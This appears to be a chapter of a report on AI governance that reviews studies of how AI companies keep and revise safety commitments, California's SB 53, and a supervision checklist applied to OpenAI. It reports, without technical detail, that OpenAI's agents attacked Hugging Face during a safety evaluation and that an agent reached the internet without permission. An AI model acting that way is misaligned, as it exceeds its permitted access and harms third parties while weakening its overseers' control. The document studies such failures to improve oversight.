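*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored companies' publicly disclosed actions against a detailed rubric based on the commitments they made in 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, at 13 per cent. All six companies then in the Frontier Model Forum scored at least 60 per cent. The White House had created no way to monitor the commitments, and many were so vague that it was unclear what would fulfil them.

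Since the rubric relies on disclosure, a company that protects its models well but says little about it can get a low score. A high score can also mislead, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face less than a year after the study appeared. Companies also tend to keep some promises better than others. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites research that found companies most committed to measures such as watermarking AI-generated content and least committed to securing model weights.

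In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was about 18 per cent. A company that adopted every leading practice already in use among its peers would score 54 per cent, so most could improve greatly without inventing anything. They accept that low scores may be natural in a young field. They also found that vague commitments make it difficult to tell whether a company has kept them, which is a more serious problem for a supervisor than the low scores.

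Companies can also change a commitment before anyone checks it. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected 43 versions of twelve developers' frameworks and traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions. Zhu counted a change as material if it altered, for example, the threshold, the strength of the obligation or what happens when a model fails a test, then compared each material change with the developer's own explanation of the revision.

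Eight of the twelve revisions came with an explanation. Those eight made 392 material changes, and for 252 of them (64 per cent), readers could not learn from the explanation which commitment had changed and in which direction. For 30 per cent, the explanation did not mention even the general kind of commitment. Across all twelve revisions, 75 per cent of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. Developers left 70 per cent of weakenings unidentified, compared with 52 per cent of strengthenings.

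Google DeepMind originally illustrated one of its thresholds for automated research with a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress. The revised version referred only to "historical rates", while the company announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. A supervisor would find the new threshold much harder to enforce.

Zhu used Claude models to help code the changes and check the coding, and no other person coded them independently. The models often disagreed about whether a developer had fully or only partly announced a change. When two other models recoded a sample, the share of unidentified changes fell by 3 to 6 percentage points, but most changes were still weakenings. Zhu warns against inferring that companies hid changes deliberately, since the people who write an announcement may simply be proud of what they added.

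A marked-up copy showing every edit would solve much of this. Anthropic has published one for five of its seven revisions, but not for the largest, in which Zhu found that 58 of 86 changes were unidentified. The EU's AI Office already receives signatories' updated frameworks within five business days, so it could make the same comparison for each signatory. None of these studies shows whether a company ran the tests it promised, which outsiders cannot establish from public documents alone.

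### The first year of SB 53

California meant SB 53 to produce evidence for later laws. After almost a year, it has produced a lot of paperwork, but there is little public evidence that it has changed how developers behave.

The attack on Hugging Face was the law's first major test. On 10 August Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told a state hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. The office later told Mission Local that lawmakers had not intended AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident. According to KQED, the attack did not have to be reported partly because the law excludes safety evaluations like the one OpenAI was running. Mission Local says the law did not cover the later incidents at Anthropic and Meta either.

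At the same hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. Yet CalMatters (2025) explains that lawmakers and the governor can receive incident reports that the public cannot request. Companies may redact what they consider trade secrets even from those copies.

The law gives developers some control over when they submit other evidence. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page quotes a clause that lets a large developer submit its summaries of internal-use risk on "another reasonable schedule" instead of every three months. According to Counsel Stack's text of the law, the office must review incident reports from developers but doesn't have to review those from the public.

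*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) argues that even though SB 53 does not require outside evaluation, developers have only weak incentives to mislead in their reports, because a false statement leaves a written record that regulators can use later. That record can deter a company, but only if somebody eventually compares it with what happened. California's investigators did so for OpenAI only after an attack that another company had detected.

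Zhu's figures do not show an improvement either. Readers could not identify 60 per cent of material changes in the three explained revisions completed before SB 53 took effect, and 67 per cent in the five completed afterwards. Eight revisions are too few to show that the law made anything worse, but its requirement to justify changes has not visibly made them easier to follow. OpenAI itself called for tougher rules in August, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

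This record is weaker evidence about supervision than it might seem, because SB 53 relies on disclosure and California has no officials inside the companies who can inspect a training run or delay a release. The first year mainly shows what happens when a state asks for reports but has no supervisor to follow up on them.

### Five questions to ask of any scheme

Rosenbacke and colleagues want companies to explain who controls a decision by giving a name, a date, a number, and a stop that someone has used or tested in front of an independent observer. They prefer an admission that a company has never stopped anything to a description of its process. Their requirements, with added questions about publication and speed, make a checklist that works for companies, evaluators and governments.

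| Question | Convincing evidence | Weak evidence |
|---|---|---|
| **Who can stop a release?** | A named person whom the company cannot dismiss for using the power | A committee that makes recommendations |
| **Has anyone tested the stop?** | A real stop, or a drill that an outsider watched | A written procedure |
| **Which decisions changed after a challenge?** | Dated examples, with the number of challenges that managers rejected | The number of meetings or reports |
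| **What have checkers published against the company's wishes?** | A critical finding, with enough evidence to judge it | A right to publish that nobody has used |
| **How long does a response take?** | Times for all serious alerts, counted from the first sign | A target |

The percentage of staff challenges that lead managers to change a decision can mislead. If staff challenge 40 decisions and managers change ten, the rate is 25 per cent. At another company, staff who are afraid to object unless they are certain may challenge only two decisions and win both, for a rate of 100 per cent. A company could also inflate its figure by proposing reckless plans that it expects to withdraw. The supervisor should therefore read a sample of the decisions as well as counting them.

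### Applying the questions to OpenAI

OpenAI currently combines its own safety process with outside evaluators. This arrangement is a useful case because the public knows an unusual amount about how it has worked.

OpenAI's leaders can stop a release, as when the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra and its head of safety explained why. No one outside the company has that power. In October, Rosenbacke and colleagues found no laboratory that had described who outside the company could stop anything. The agreements OpenAI signed with evaluators in November let them criticise a release but not block it.

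OpenAI halted its evaluations in July and later paused training. It also paused some internal work on Astra when the model reached a critical safety threshold, according to Fortune (2026). These cases show that the company can stop work when its leaders agree, but not whether anyone could stop it over their objections.

One sign that supervision works is that decisions change after a challenge. OpenAI shelved a planned release because of poor test results, but after the alert of 27 June, staff investigated and let the evaluation continue. Outsiders cannot tell which case is more typical without knowing how many other warnings OpenAI received and rejected. The October dismissals may have discouraged staff from objecting.

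**What have checkers published against the company's wishes?** OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research investigate the Hugging Face incident, but only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July. Mission Local reports that the two groups agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, or how well it had investigated and repaired the failure. They could therefore report a lot about what the agents did, but very little about how OpenAI's managers had performed. Some of the most damaging claims about the company have come from state investigators, who did not need its permission.

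**How long does a response take?** OpenAI began stopping the evaluations 54 days after an agent first reached the internet without permission, and 22 days after the June alert. Meeting its new 30-minute limit for the most severe alerts would be a large improvement, but the limit is only a target so far. A supervisor could check it by setting off unannounced test alerts and timing the response, including some alerts that look minor at first, as the warning signs did in May.
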